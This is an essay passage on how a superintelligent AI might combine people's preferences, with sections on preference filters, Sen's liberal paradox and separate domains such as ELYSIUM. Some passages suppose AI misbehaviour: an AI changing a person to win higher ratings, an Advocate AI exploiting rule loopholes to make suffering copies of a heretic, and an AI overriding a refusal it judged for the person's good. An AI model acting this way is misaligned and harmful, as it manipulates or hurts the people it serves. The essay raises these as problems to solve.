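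Dworkin described counting external preferences as "double counting". H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring them looks more like undercounting, and Dworkin later explained that the phrase only summarised his argument. He argued that utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should get less of what they want. Chang sees no strict contradiction here, since a utilitarian can believe the Nazi is wrong and still count his wish. But her policies would then depend on how many people hold theories she thinks are false.

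Unlike the Nazi, Mira's neighbour thinks her happiness matters as much as anybody's and wants more of it for her. Dworkin's rule still excludes his wish, because it covers kind external preferences as well as cruel ones.

In an essay on morality and rational behaviour, Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up welfare, proposed a narrower exclusion, of antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. In his view, a spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". This exclusion would protect Mira from the preferences of a neighbour who resented her contentment, but not from those of one who wished her well. According to Chang, Harsanyi later endorsed excluding all external preferences.

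Every filter needs a moral standard, and people disagree about which one to use. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and that we find sadism repugnant because sadists do harm. Harsanyi admitted in a note that moral philosophy still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Yudkowsky's objection to building in rights therefore applies to filters too. But if extrapolated humanity chooses the filter, the AI first has to know which wishes to count in that choice. If it counts all of them, Mira's neighbours will help decide whether their own wishes about her should count, so starting without a filter also favours one side.

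A filter can also exclude too much. Dworkin would have ignored even preferences about one's own life if they rested on a moral view about others, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that other people can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed Dworkin's rule would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would count people's moral views when they shape what people want for themselves, but not when people want to impose them on others. Mira's love of her songs would then still count even if it rests partly on her belief that a simple life is good.

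### Cederborg's rule

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests a filter with two exceptions. If a preference is about a person called Steve, the AI takes it into account only if

1. the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everybody, so Steve gets no special treatment. Cederborg offers the rule as one example of the many possible designs that would give people real influence over the AI's preferences about them. He considers such influence necessary for an acceptable design but not sufficient.

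The second exception keeps many everyday preferences about other people in the calculation. For example, Mira's friend wants her at dinner because dinner is dull without her. This preference counts because Mira is glad to go, even though it doesn't come from concern for her.

Cederborg designed the rule to end the fanatics' power over the heretics in the parliament whose baseline is a random dictator. Under the rule, the AI ignores the fanatics' wish for the worst punishment, because the wish isn't based on concern for the heretics, who would never approve of it. The fanatics' delegates have to negotiate as if the fanatics didn't have the wish, so the heretics' delegates have no reason to accept a lesser punishment to avoid the worst one. In Yudkowsky's calculation, where 1% of people are trolls, the rule means the others would give up at most about a hundredth of a good future instead of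 all of it. Because the parliament votes once, on which successor AI to build, the delegates can't vote for a successor designed to punish heretics later.

Cederborg thinks the threat could return only if someone defined the terms in a very convoluted way. But a fanatic who believes that pain will save heretics' souls could easily describe his wish to hurt them as concern for them. The protection then depends on extrapolating what he would want if he "knew more", which should correct his belief about souls, if it is wrong, before the delegates meet.

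### When the majority means well

Mira's neighbour may not be making such a mistake. He knows how much she enjoys her songs, has compared the two kinds of life as carefully as anyone can, and thinks she would be better off with richer pleasures. His wish passes the first test. If all 99 villagers feel as he does, the AI counts every one of their preferences, and the sum is the same as it was without the rule. The rule excludes malicious preferences but can still allow paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for her own good.

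How serious this is depends on what "concern for well-being" means. If the AI considers only motives, anyone who sincerely wishes Mira well may have a say in her tastes. If it considers whether the change would benefit her, it needs an account of what benefits people. An account based on pleasure would count the neighbour's wish whenever opera would give her more pleasure.

Harsanyi's account gives more weight to her preferences. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but by this he meant their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Someone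 who considered only his comfort would have given him the painkillers and, on Harsanyi's view, would have been wrong about what was good for him.

By this standard, wanting Mira to love opera serves her good only if a well-informed and clear-headed Mira would want it too. The first test then adds little to the second. Harsanyi's conditions are also milder than those of coherent extrapolated volition, because they correct her facts and reasoning but don't have her grow up further among people who love opera.

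John Stuart Mill went further in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that a person's own good, physical or moral, does not justify forcing her to do anything, even if it would make her happier. Mill might have ranked Mira's pleasures low, but he would not have let her neighbours replace them.

Programmers who agreed with Mill could drop the first exception and count only the wishes that Mira approves of. But some people can't approve of anything. Suppose a mother wants her baby vaccinated, and the baby wants not to feel a needle. If the mother's wish counts only with the baby's approval, the baby's wish to avoid the needle is the only one that counts. A compromise would keep the exception for concern about another person but let that person refuse.

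| Somebody's wish | Concern or approval | Approval only | Concern, unless the person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fanatic wants Mira punished | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| A friend wants Mira at dinner, and she is glad to go | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A mother wants her baby vaccinated | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| The neighbour wants Mira to love opera, for her own sake | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |

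The last column looks best, but how well it protects Mira depends on which version of her can refuse. Cederborg's rule is based on what Steve *would* approve of. If the AI consults a Mira whom it has extrapolated until she loves opera, she will approve of the neighbour's wish. The power to refuse protects Mira's tastes only if it belongs to the present Mira, once she has the relevant facts.

The AI could also require approval from both the person as she is now and the calmer, better-informed person she could be. Suppose Mira comes home from a party where people laughed at her, and tells her neighbour to go ahead and reform her. A calmer and better-informed Mira would know that she'd regret it, and her refusal would stop the plan. Giving both selves a veto also makes it harder to make changes that some people would have been grateful for. A drug addict who turns down treatment today might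 be very glad of it in a year. Harsanyi proposes going by the addict's own well-considered judgement, and treating a serious effort to get medical help as evidence of what he really prefers. That covers addicts who want to stop but lack the willpower. Addicts who have thought it over and want to carry on could still veto treatment.

Harsanyi also suggests a softer way to protect choice. He was worried that utilitarianism would forbid him to read a novel while he could be helping the poor, so he gave free personal choice a value of its own, V. If the best option is worth W* and a lesser one W**, the lesser one is also permissible as long as

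W** + V ≥ W*.

The same sum could apply to Mira. If her songs are worth 10 to her and choosing for herself is worth 3, the total is 13, so the AI may leave her alone if a life of opera would be worth 12. It could no longer do so if opera would be worth 14, and a superintelligence might well find a life worth that much to her. A veto would protect her choice however much the alternative was worth.

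### When a preference is about someone

All these rules require the AI to recognise which preferences are about Mira. Critics of Dworkin doubted that anyone could draw that line clearly, as BLTC Research's *Preference*, a reprinted dictionary entry, notes. Her neighbour could word his wish in several ways:

- He wants Mira to love opera.
- He wants to live in a world where nobody spends a whole life on light comedies.
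- He wants someone next door to talk to about opera.
- He wants the satisfaction of knowing that his neighbours love opera.

The second wish doesn't name Mira, but it can't come true unless she changes, so a filter that checked only for names would miss it. A fanatic could get around the filter in the same way by saying that he has no wish about heretics and only wants an ethical AI, by which he means one that punishes them.

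The third wish is about the neighbour's own life. He can get what he wants without Mira if someone else on the street likes opera or the AI introduces him to other enthusiasts. The fourth wish is the first in different words. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what a personal good is, and that if satisfying an external preference can count as one, every external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant something narrower, such as a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

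An AI that could model the neighbour's mind might separate his reasons by imagining that only Mira's tastes change, while his own life stays exactly the same, including everything he sees and believes. If he would still rather she loved opera, that part of his wish is about her. Suppose 0.15 of his 0.2 points are about her and 0.05 come from having company. The AI counts only the 0.05. Across 99 villagers this comes to 4.95 points, less than the 10 that Mira would lose, so she keeps her evenings. If 0.15 points came from having company instead, the villagers' legitimate interest would come to 14.85 points and outweigh hers, unless they could find company elsewhere. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee her anything when her way of life affects other people's.

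This test won't work for everyone. The person who wants a dark night sky wants it for herself, but she can have it only if companies stop launching satellites that other people want. If any preference that affects someone counts as being about them, she needs the approval of everybody who uses a satellite, and they need hers. With 8 billion people, almost no preference would pass. If "about" covers only a person's own mind, body and private life, the AI can count both wishes, but the test doesn't protect hers. Whether she gets a dark sky then depends on how the AI combines preferences.

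The narrow reading seems to be the only workable one, and it suits Mira quite well because her mind and her evenings are clearly her own. But it handles some edge cases poorly. For example, if the owner of the last archive of old songs wanted to delete it, that would count as a preference about his own property.

### Prude, Lewd and the book

Giving people even a little control over their own affairs can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which few people want to give up and which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. Sen (1970) proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He started from choices that a liberal society should leave to the individual, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority would like to decide for you.

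Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would hate to read it, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him even more. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's embarrassment at reading it even more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

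Let each of them control his own reading and nothing else.

1. If Lewd isn't reading the book, whether Prude reads it is Prude's business. He would rather not, so "nobody" has to rank above "Prude".
2. If Prude isn't reading it, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business. He would like to, so "Lewd" has to rank above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" has to rank above "Lewd".

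The AI now ranks "Prude" above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude", so whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher. A method for combining preferences must work for whatever people want, so this one case shows that no method can always respect both unanimous preferences and even this much personal control.

The problem also arises under other definitions of freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of it in Philip Pettit's republican account, which holds that people are free only if nobody else has the power to interfere with them at will. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the conflict can persist even when each person understands and describes the same events differently.

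The paradox threatens Mira less than it may seem to, because it arises when Prude and Lewd each care more about the other's reading than about their own. Mira doesn't, and a preference can't be unanimous if she objects to it. But the paradox is a problem for the filters, because an AI that ignored external preferences would give the book to Lewd, although both Prude and Lewd would rather Prude got it. The AI could also ignore external preferences when checking for unanimity. Chang notes that this would remove the conflict, since Prude has no personal wish to read the book, but he thinks the Pareto principle should reflect everything that people want.

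In reply, Allan Gibbard proposed letting people give up their rights. Prude promises to read the book, Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it. Sen complained that Gibbard always lets unanimity override personal rights. Chang answers that the meddling wish prevails only because the person who holds it cares more about it than about what he himself reads, and that overruling him would be paternalistic.

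Sen had two further objections to the trade. Lewd may be unable to make sure that Prude actually reads the book, though a superintelligence could presumably check. And the two men might refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business, even if both would be happier after trading. Chang replies that in that case they don't prefer the trade, all things considered. An AI that defined "better off" as "happier" could decide that Mira and her neighbour would both be happier if she loved opera, treat the change as unanimous, and carry it out even though she had turned it down. If people are to be able to give up their rights, the AI has to wait until they agree to do so.

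Cederborg's second exception works rather like Gibbard's trade. Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm is hardly concern for Prude, but Prude might approve of the AI counting it if Lewd approves of the AI counting Prude's wish in return. The AI would need to act on both approvals or neither. If it counted only Prude's wish, it might leave the book unread, which is the outcome Lewd likes least.

Robert Nozick answered Sen differently. He argued that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, which leaves society nothing to rank. In Mira's village, before anyone's preferences are combined, the programmers would rule out every option in which the AI changes her against her will. Majority vote, adding up preferences and bargaining would then all leave her tastes alone,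 and the villagers could still use any of these methods to decide about the street lamps.

If the AI only strikes out options, it still counts the villagers' wish that Mira loved opera and may pursue it through the options that remain. Filtering out the wish avoids this. The two methods work better together, because filtering removes the AI's reason to change her, and striking out options protects her if the filter wrongly lets a wish through.

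### Boundaries as something people value

The programmers might not need to build in this control if people, once extrapolated, wanted everyone to have it anyway. Carlsmith gives some reason to hope they would in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He argues that human ethics includes a kind of niceness, which gives other people's preferences some weight in their own right even when we don't share them, and boundaries around what is properly someone's own business. A "meddling preference" is a wish about what somebody else does inside those boundaries.

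Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one quirk is that they fill their own backyards with paperclips. One of their neighbours, Jim, watches trashy television in a drunken haze. A utilitarian might calculate that Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart, but a liberal would leave him alone as long as he isn't hurting anybody. Mira has an even stronger claim to be left alone, since she is sober.

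If people value boundaries for their own sake, the neighbour wants Mira to love opera but also wants the decision to be hers. On reflection, he might prefer that nobody, including an AI acting for him, make her love opera without her agreement. The AI could then discount his meddling under "were more the people we wished we were", much as it discounts Fred's hatred. If enough people felt this way, they would agree on a general rule against changing anyone's harmless tastes without permission. Carlsmith finds a similar spirit in CEV itself, since Yudkowsky's reasons for consulting all of humanity include fairness and not being a jerk. But somebody could value giving everyone a say in the future without valuing each person's control over their own life.

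The hope depends on people valuing boundaries for their own sake, because a majority with a superintelligence at its disposal no longer needs tolerance to avoid a damaging fight. Carlsmith suspects that we came to value niceness for itself partly because societies that practised it did well. This origin doesn't make the value fake, just as parents don't stop loving their children when they learn that their love has an evolutionary explanation. But some people may discover on reflection that they left others alone only because changing them was too much trouble, and the AI would then find no such value in them to preserve.

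One way to tell the difference is to imagine someone who could interfere without effort or risk. Carlsmith imagines a man who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation that spends all its resources on paperclips and contains no suffering. The man is far more powerful than anyone around him and likes fun much better than paperclips, yet Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave the inhabitants alone. Many readers will probably agree, but that is an intuition about one case. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the ethic behind it is settled, or that agents in general would converge on it.

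The value also has exceptions. Nearly everyone thinks outsiders should step in when parents abuse a child at home. Carlsmith observes that such exceptions often exist to stop someone from violating another person's boundaries, which Mira does not do. But extrapolated people might come to see a lifetime of light comedies as a kind of self-neglect harmful enough to justify stepping in. They could still firmly support boundaries, just as people today who believe in personal freedom may support compulsory treatment for someone who is starving herself.

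Carlsmith also doubts that boundaries are enough for a good future. Everyone could respect them perfectly in a world that had lost love, joy and beauty, so he thinks the people who care about such things need enough power to keep them going. This gives opera lovers a reason to care how many people live as Mira does. One person with her taste doesn't endanger opera. They might worry if 99% of humanity wanted nothing but familiar songs, though her taste would then no longer be unusual.

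## Giving each person a separate domain or share of resources

Several writers have proposed giving everyone something like a world of their own. Opera lovers would then have less reason to care how many people live like Mira. The AI would rarely need to weigh her wishes against her neighbour's, because their wishes would seldom be about the same place.

### A simulated universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the values probably can't be combined without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping that step and having a superintelligence run a separate simulation for each person. Each simulation would be realistic enough that its user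 couldn't tell it from the physical world, and the superintelligence would keep adjusting it to suit that person. Users could live in the simulation as software, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could run trillions of such simulations, enough for all 8 billion people.

He claims that this would be better than any compromise for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to be served less well. That exception is broader than it seems, because it includes both sadists and Mira's neighbour, who would be sorry if she got a universe full of light comedies. He also overlooks people who want something that no simulation contains, such as a dark sky over the real Earth.

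Separation doesn't solve the problems of extrapolation either. Yampolskiy would fit each universe to its user's personal CEV, so if the AI concluded that an extrapolated Mira would love opera, she might get a universe full of it. He suggests some useful checks, such as asking users for their opinion inside the simulation, showing them recordings of themselves from outside it, or letting them try other universes before they judge their own. The AI could also ask other people to review the result, but that would give Mira's neighbour a say again.

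An AI that wanted high ratings could also change Mira to make her easier to please. Yampolskiy assumes that a well-aligned AI wouldn't do this, so even with no neighbours to interfere, whether she stays as she is still depends on what the AI wants. He counts it as an advantage that a failure of the AI would damage only the simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants, but Mira would be one of those inhabitants if she lived there as software.

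### What a domain satisfies and what it only imitates

A domain here is any physical or simulated place that one person controls. Having one gives some people exactly what they want, but others get only something that looks the same.

| Wish | What a separate domain provides |
|---|---|
| Mira wants baths, songs and comedies | What she wants |
| Mira wants nobody to change her | What she wants, if the AI running the domain leaves her alone too |
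| Mira wants her old friends to watch with her | An imitation, unless the friends choose to come |
| Her neighbour wants her to love opera | An imitation, in which a character who looks like Mira applauds |
| Someone wants to look up at a dark sky | What she wants |
| Someone wants the Earth's sky to be dark | An imitation |

A comedy shown on a simulated screen is still the same comedy. A simulated bath has no water, but Mira wants to feel warm and probably doesn't mind how the AI arranges it.

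Mira might lose her friends, though, because the other inhabitants of Yampolskiy's universes may be characters without any experiences, like the shopkeepers in a video game. They would laugh without being amused. He suggests that users should forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that they alone are real. Mira would then be much like someone in the experience machine. Forgetting might keep her from feeling lonely, but it would not bring her friends back, and she might refuse if the AI asked her beforehand.

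Yampolskiy would let people share a universe if they could accept a common set of values, and they would have a right to "divorce". A shared universe would suit each of them less well than a private one. Mira could have her friends there only if they wanted to come. One reader of a later proposal doubted that people served by a superintelligence would spend much time with ordinary humans when they could have companions made to order. If Mira's friends preferred such companions, she would lose them even though no one had broken a rule.

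### Communities with a few common rules

Nozick, who devised the experience machine, also described a less solitary arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) summarises it as a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different ideals. People may leave whenever they like, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. The blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar, with a central government that enforces a few rules on all communities.

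Mira would have company in a community of people like her, but she would have to find one. If one person in a million shares her wish never to take up anything more demanding, about 8,000 people in the world do, which is enough for a small town. If she is the only one, she can join a community that tolerates her or live alone. The right to leave lets her get away from bad neighbours, but it doesn't guarantee that she will find good ones. MacAskill's own version relies on free choice to let the best societies win out over time, and her town might not be among them if its young people leave for more demanding pursuits such as opera.

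*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) combines separate domains with extrapolation. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person would have an AI representative, called an Advocate, that would build a utopia from their extrapolated wishes, and people could pool their resources to live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere. They would forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoyed it, and the use of a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate could create a new mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent to being created.

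This proposal still requires some agreement, but on far fewer things than CEV does. Mira and her neighbour have to agree on the baseline rules and on how much each of them gets, but not about music.

### Equal shares and trade

Equal shares are the simplest division. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if 8 billion people divided it equally, each would get about a dozen. Mira could heat her baths with a tiny fraction of one star's output. A man who wants the whole galaxy would also get about a dozen stars, far fewer than he wants.

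The two of them can trade. In the village of a hundred, Mira had nothing to offer in exchange for her evenings. Now she has eleven stars she doesn't need, and she could give them to the man in return for a promise to keep the old recordings playable for as long as she lives. He would still have to persuade everyone else to sell. Mira could also offer her friends stars to watch comedies with her, though perhaps she only wants them there if they would have come anyway.

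The person who wants a dark sky over the Earth also does better than before. She could offer her spare stars to people who use satellites, and many of them might switch to another means of communication in return for a star, though a single company could still refuse.

All this depends on the starting shares. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a market can reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, and still leave billions of people in misery. Trade doesn't help a person who starts with nothing that others want. One reader of Roko's proposal thought that an aligned superintelligence could impose an equal division of computing power. That would make the bargaining unnecessary, but somebody would have to give the superintelligence that goal.

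### When compromise preserves most of what people value

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the *Better Futures* series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the future after superintelligence go well, examines how far such trades could go. In one of its examples, most people want a pleasant world by ordinary standards, while a small group of utilitarians want as much total welfare as possible. The majority could shape the Milky Way as they wish, and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get a future close to the best it can imagine.

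This works because the two sides want different amounts and can be happy in different places. Trade also works well when people value different natural features, differ in how much they mind risk or delay, or can satisfy two ideals with the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

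Mira is an ideal trading partner because extra resources soon stop making any difference to her. Forethought concludes that a small fraction of all resources might be enough to achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of many such easily satisfied views, and recommends using resources this way.

Trade does much less for people who value each additional galaxy as much as the one before. If two such people each own half the galaxies and want to fill them with different things, even a perfect compromise can't give either more than twice what they would have had alone. Often they would gain nothing. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but have different gods. Because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes, each has less to gain from trading with the other than with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

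Wealth may also make people harder to satisfy. Someone with only today's resources might give up a claim to distant galaxies in exchange for food, comfort and a long life. Once everyone has those, people may care mainly about unlimited wishes, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. The same bargaining rule could therefore give very different results depending on when people used it.

Forethought's main question, which also differs from Mira's, is whether the future would be nearly as good as possible according to the correct moral view, if there is one. In principle, a future could meet that standard without any light comedies. Forethought's conclusions about easily satisfied views apply more directly to Mira.

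### Children and created minds

A separate domain gives its owner control over a place where other people may come to exist. Suppose Mira has a daughter and raises her on light comedies. Mira's preference was about her own life, but now it shapes the life of someone who never chose it. A right to leave doesn't help a child who is too young to use it or has never heard of anywhere else.

Archipelago deals with this by limiting what parents may do. Its central government enforces strict laws on raising children. Every child must also take a class about the other communities from a government representative, who explains how to ask to leave. Mira's daughter would hear about opera whether or not her mother approved. That seems a modest imposition on Mira, since the class wouldn't change her and would give her daughter the same choice that Mira wants for herself.

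A stricter rule would eliminate ordinary childhood. The comments on *everything is okay* discuss an imagined utopia where an AI called Elua stops people from starting families in the usual way. People who want children might instead merge copies of their minds, and the merged mind, if it agreed, would modify itself until it was reasonably childlike. A fake mind without moral standing could occupy the child's body until the child was old enough. This avoids putting a new person at her parents' mercy. But many people want an ordinary baby, and for them the substitute would be an imitation of something most societies allow.

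Owners could also create adults. Roko expects most people with enough resources to want a utopia full of other humans, with themselves at the top. His example is a man in a volcano lair whose companions exist only to adore him. They consent to this, although they could have had better lives elsewhere. Consent offers them little protection if the owner designed them to give it. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the same worry about digital servants designed never to complain.

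Roko suggests requiring informed consent, backed by tests of how much of a created mind's existence is miserable. He would accept a companion who is briefly a little sad, but not one whom the owner beats and keeps unhappy. He also objects to banning such companions, because a ban would prevent lives they would have enjoyed. That objection is weak in one respect, since a mind that nobody creates isn't deprived of anything it was counting on. Enforcing any such limit would also require somebody to inspect private domains.

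The neighbour could use the same power to create a woman exactly like Mira except that she loves opera. She would be a puppet if she had no experiences, but if she had them she would be a real person, who may be perfectly happy. Mira has not changed, so the rule against changing people without permission does not apply, though she might still hate the idea of a converted version of herself next door.

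### Whether the rules could hold

Cederborg used this kind of case as an objection in the comments on Roko's proposal. He imagines Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anybody but thinks that any ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob's Advocate therefore looks for a way to punish Steve, a heretic, without breaking any of the baseline rules.

The Advocate works out who Steve might have become in different circumstances and creates that person, whom Cederborg calls OldSteve. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created. He then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time.

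Roko answered that this would be a problem only if the Advocates were far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg replied that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. OldSteve breaks no rule, so a more powerful enforcer would not stop the Advocate. Banning this trick wouldn't help much either, since a clever Advocate could find another.

Roko then granted that the system preventing attacks and the systems carrying out people's extrapolated wishes were "potentially pushing against each other". He compared this to the tension between police and self-interest in any society, and thought separation would ease it because most crimes happen between people who live near each other and hardly anybody pursues a stranger across continents. He argued that a police force that could read minds and had no other duties could probably stop the few who did. He also suggested that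 the rules could come from an AI-assisted negotiation instead of from humans alone.

Cederborg seems right about the rules as written. Roko's answer works better if the enforcer understands what the rules are for and would stop OldSteve's creation even though no rule mentions it. But that enforcer would be a superintelligence acting in everyone's domain on its own view of what counts as harm. People would have to agree on that view, and if most of them thought a lifetime of light comedies was a kind of self-neglect, the enforcer might intervene in Mira's domain.

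Roko proposed two further safeguards. One is a "cosmic block", which would keep chosen utopias from receiving any information about you except the results of a few tests, such as whether torture is taking place. Bob's Advocate couldn't target Steve if it didn't know he existed. But Bob may have met Steve before the utopias began, and Cederborg pointed out that the AI would then have to delete Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. Advocates would have to extrapolate people with large gaps in their memories, and a clever Advocate might still find Steve from his effects on other people. Roko also worried that Bob's Advocate could create someone similar to Steve and mistreat that person instead.

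The other safeguard is a simulated war. If one person uses resources on a computation, anyone else can stop it by giving up an equal amount, and both amounts are destroyed. People who hate what happens in someone else's utopia could then stop it without attacking the whole system, and both sides have a reason to negotiate because both would lose resources.

This rule would be very bad for Mira, because stopping a computation takes as many resources as running it, and her evenings take almost none to run. If they use a millionth of her share, her neighbour can stop them with a millionth of his. She could restart them and he could stop them again until both ran out, but two neighbours acting together could outlast her.

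Cederborg found the same weakness on a larger scale. Ten people with simple needs could use nine tenths of their shares to shut down everything that nine others owned, and live comfortably on the rest. A 55% majority could give up 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45%. Only 10% would remain, but people who need as little as Mira might not mind living on that. Roko replied that such a determined majority would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg answered that people may do something when they lose nothing they care about by doing it, even if they wouldn't take risks for it beforehand.

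He would rather use the kind of filter he proposed for CEV to prevent the Advocates from wanting to hurt anyone. Roko thought that sharing influence over one AI's preferences would cause more conflict than giving people separate places. But the two ideas can work together. Bob's Advocate could build his utopia without adopting his wish to see Steve punished. The neighbour's Advocate could build an opera house without wanting Mira in it, provided that the filter also lets her refuse well-meant wishes.

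### Threats and concentrated power

People can take other people's shares by making threats, even if they never carry one out. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whatever he decides, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

Forethought considers threats one of the main dangers to compromise. Even if only a small but significant share of resources went to carrying out threats, the harm could outweigh most of the good on any view that treats suffering as much worse than happiness is good. If society could prevent threats, trade should give people whose wishes have a limit nearly everything they want, but not people who always want more. Forethought isn't sure, though, that people would agree to a legal system that reliably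 prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

Roko would forbid threats in the way that countries forbid protection rackets. Cederborg worries about people who aren't bluffing. If ten of Mira's neighbours really would prefer to shut down her domain if she kept her comedies, and the rules only banned them from saying so, they would shut it down without warning her, so the rules have to forbid the harm itself.

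Concentrated power prevents trade at an earlier stage. If a handful of people own everything, they may not include anyone with Mira's unusual views, and she would depend on one of them being generous. Distributing resources widely isn't enough if a majority can ban whatever it doesn't value. If light comedies were banned, Mira couldn't use her dozen stars for the purpose she cares about. Forethought lists both concentrated power and such bans as obstacles.

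### What to leave undivided, and for how long

Complete separation also makes it harder to fulfil wishes that people share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of himself a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to something everyone values, such as a flourishing civilisation. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all agreed to fund the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies' worth of something he values a thousandth as much, so he would be a thousand times better off.

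Each owner would do better still if the others paid for the shared good and he didn't. Advanced technology might even let him change himself so that he no longer valued it and had no reason to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts will solve this problem and tentatively favours spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for the shared goods they vote for. The argument depends on what people want. For example, if everyone spent a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, better coordination wouldn't increase that spending.

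Mira would lose little to a tax, since she has more stars than she needs, and the tax might fund an archive of old songs if enough people valued one. But a government able to tax every domain has some power over all of them, including hers. A constitution could limit the government to collecting resources and forbid it to change anyone's tastes.

Whether the division is permanent also matters. Yudkowsky's worry about rules that nobody can later change applies here too, since shares of the galaxy would be hard to take back once people had settled there. MacAskill proposes aiming first for "viatopia", an intermediate state that is on course for a nearly ideal future without having chosen one. He defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. It might have material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, ways to benefit from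 trade, and institutions that keep many futures possible while people reflect on what they want.

Commenters on his essay questioned whether people would be any better at designing a viatopia than a utopia, and whether they could agree on which arguments should win in the meantime. The second doubt is serious for someone with Mira's tastes, because a society that expects better arguments to prevail may see her refusal to change as a sign that she hasn't finished reflecting.

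But keeping options open doesn't require her to wait. A society could put off dividing the galaxies for a thousand years and still give her a house with hot water, a collection of recordings and a lock on the door, because none of these would stop anyone from choosing a different future later.
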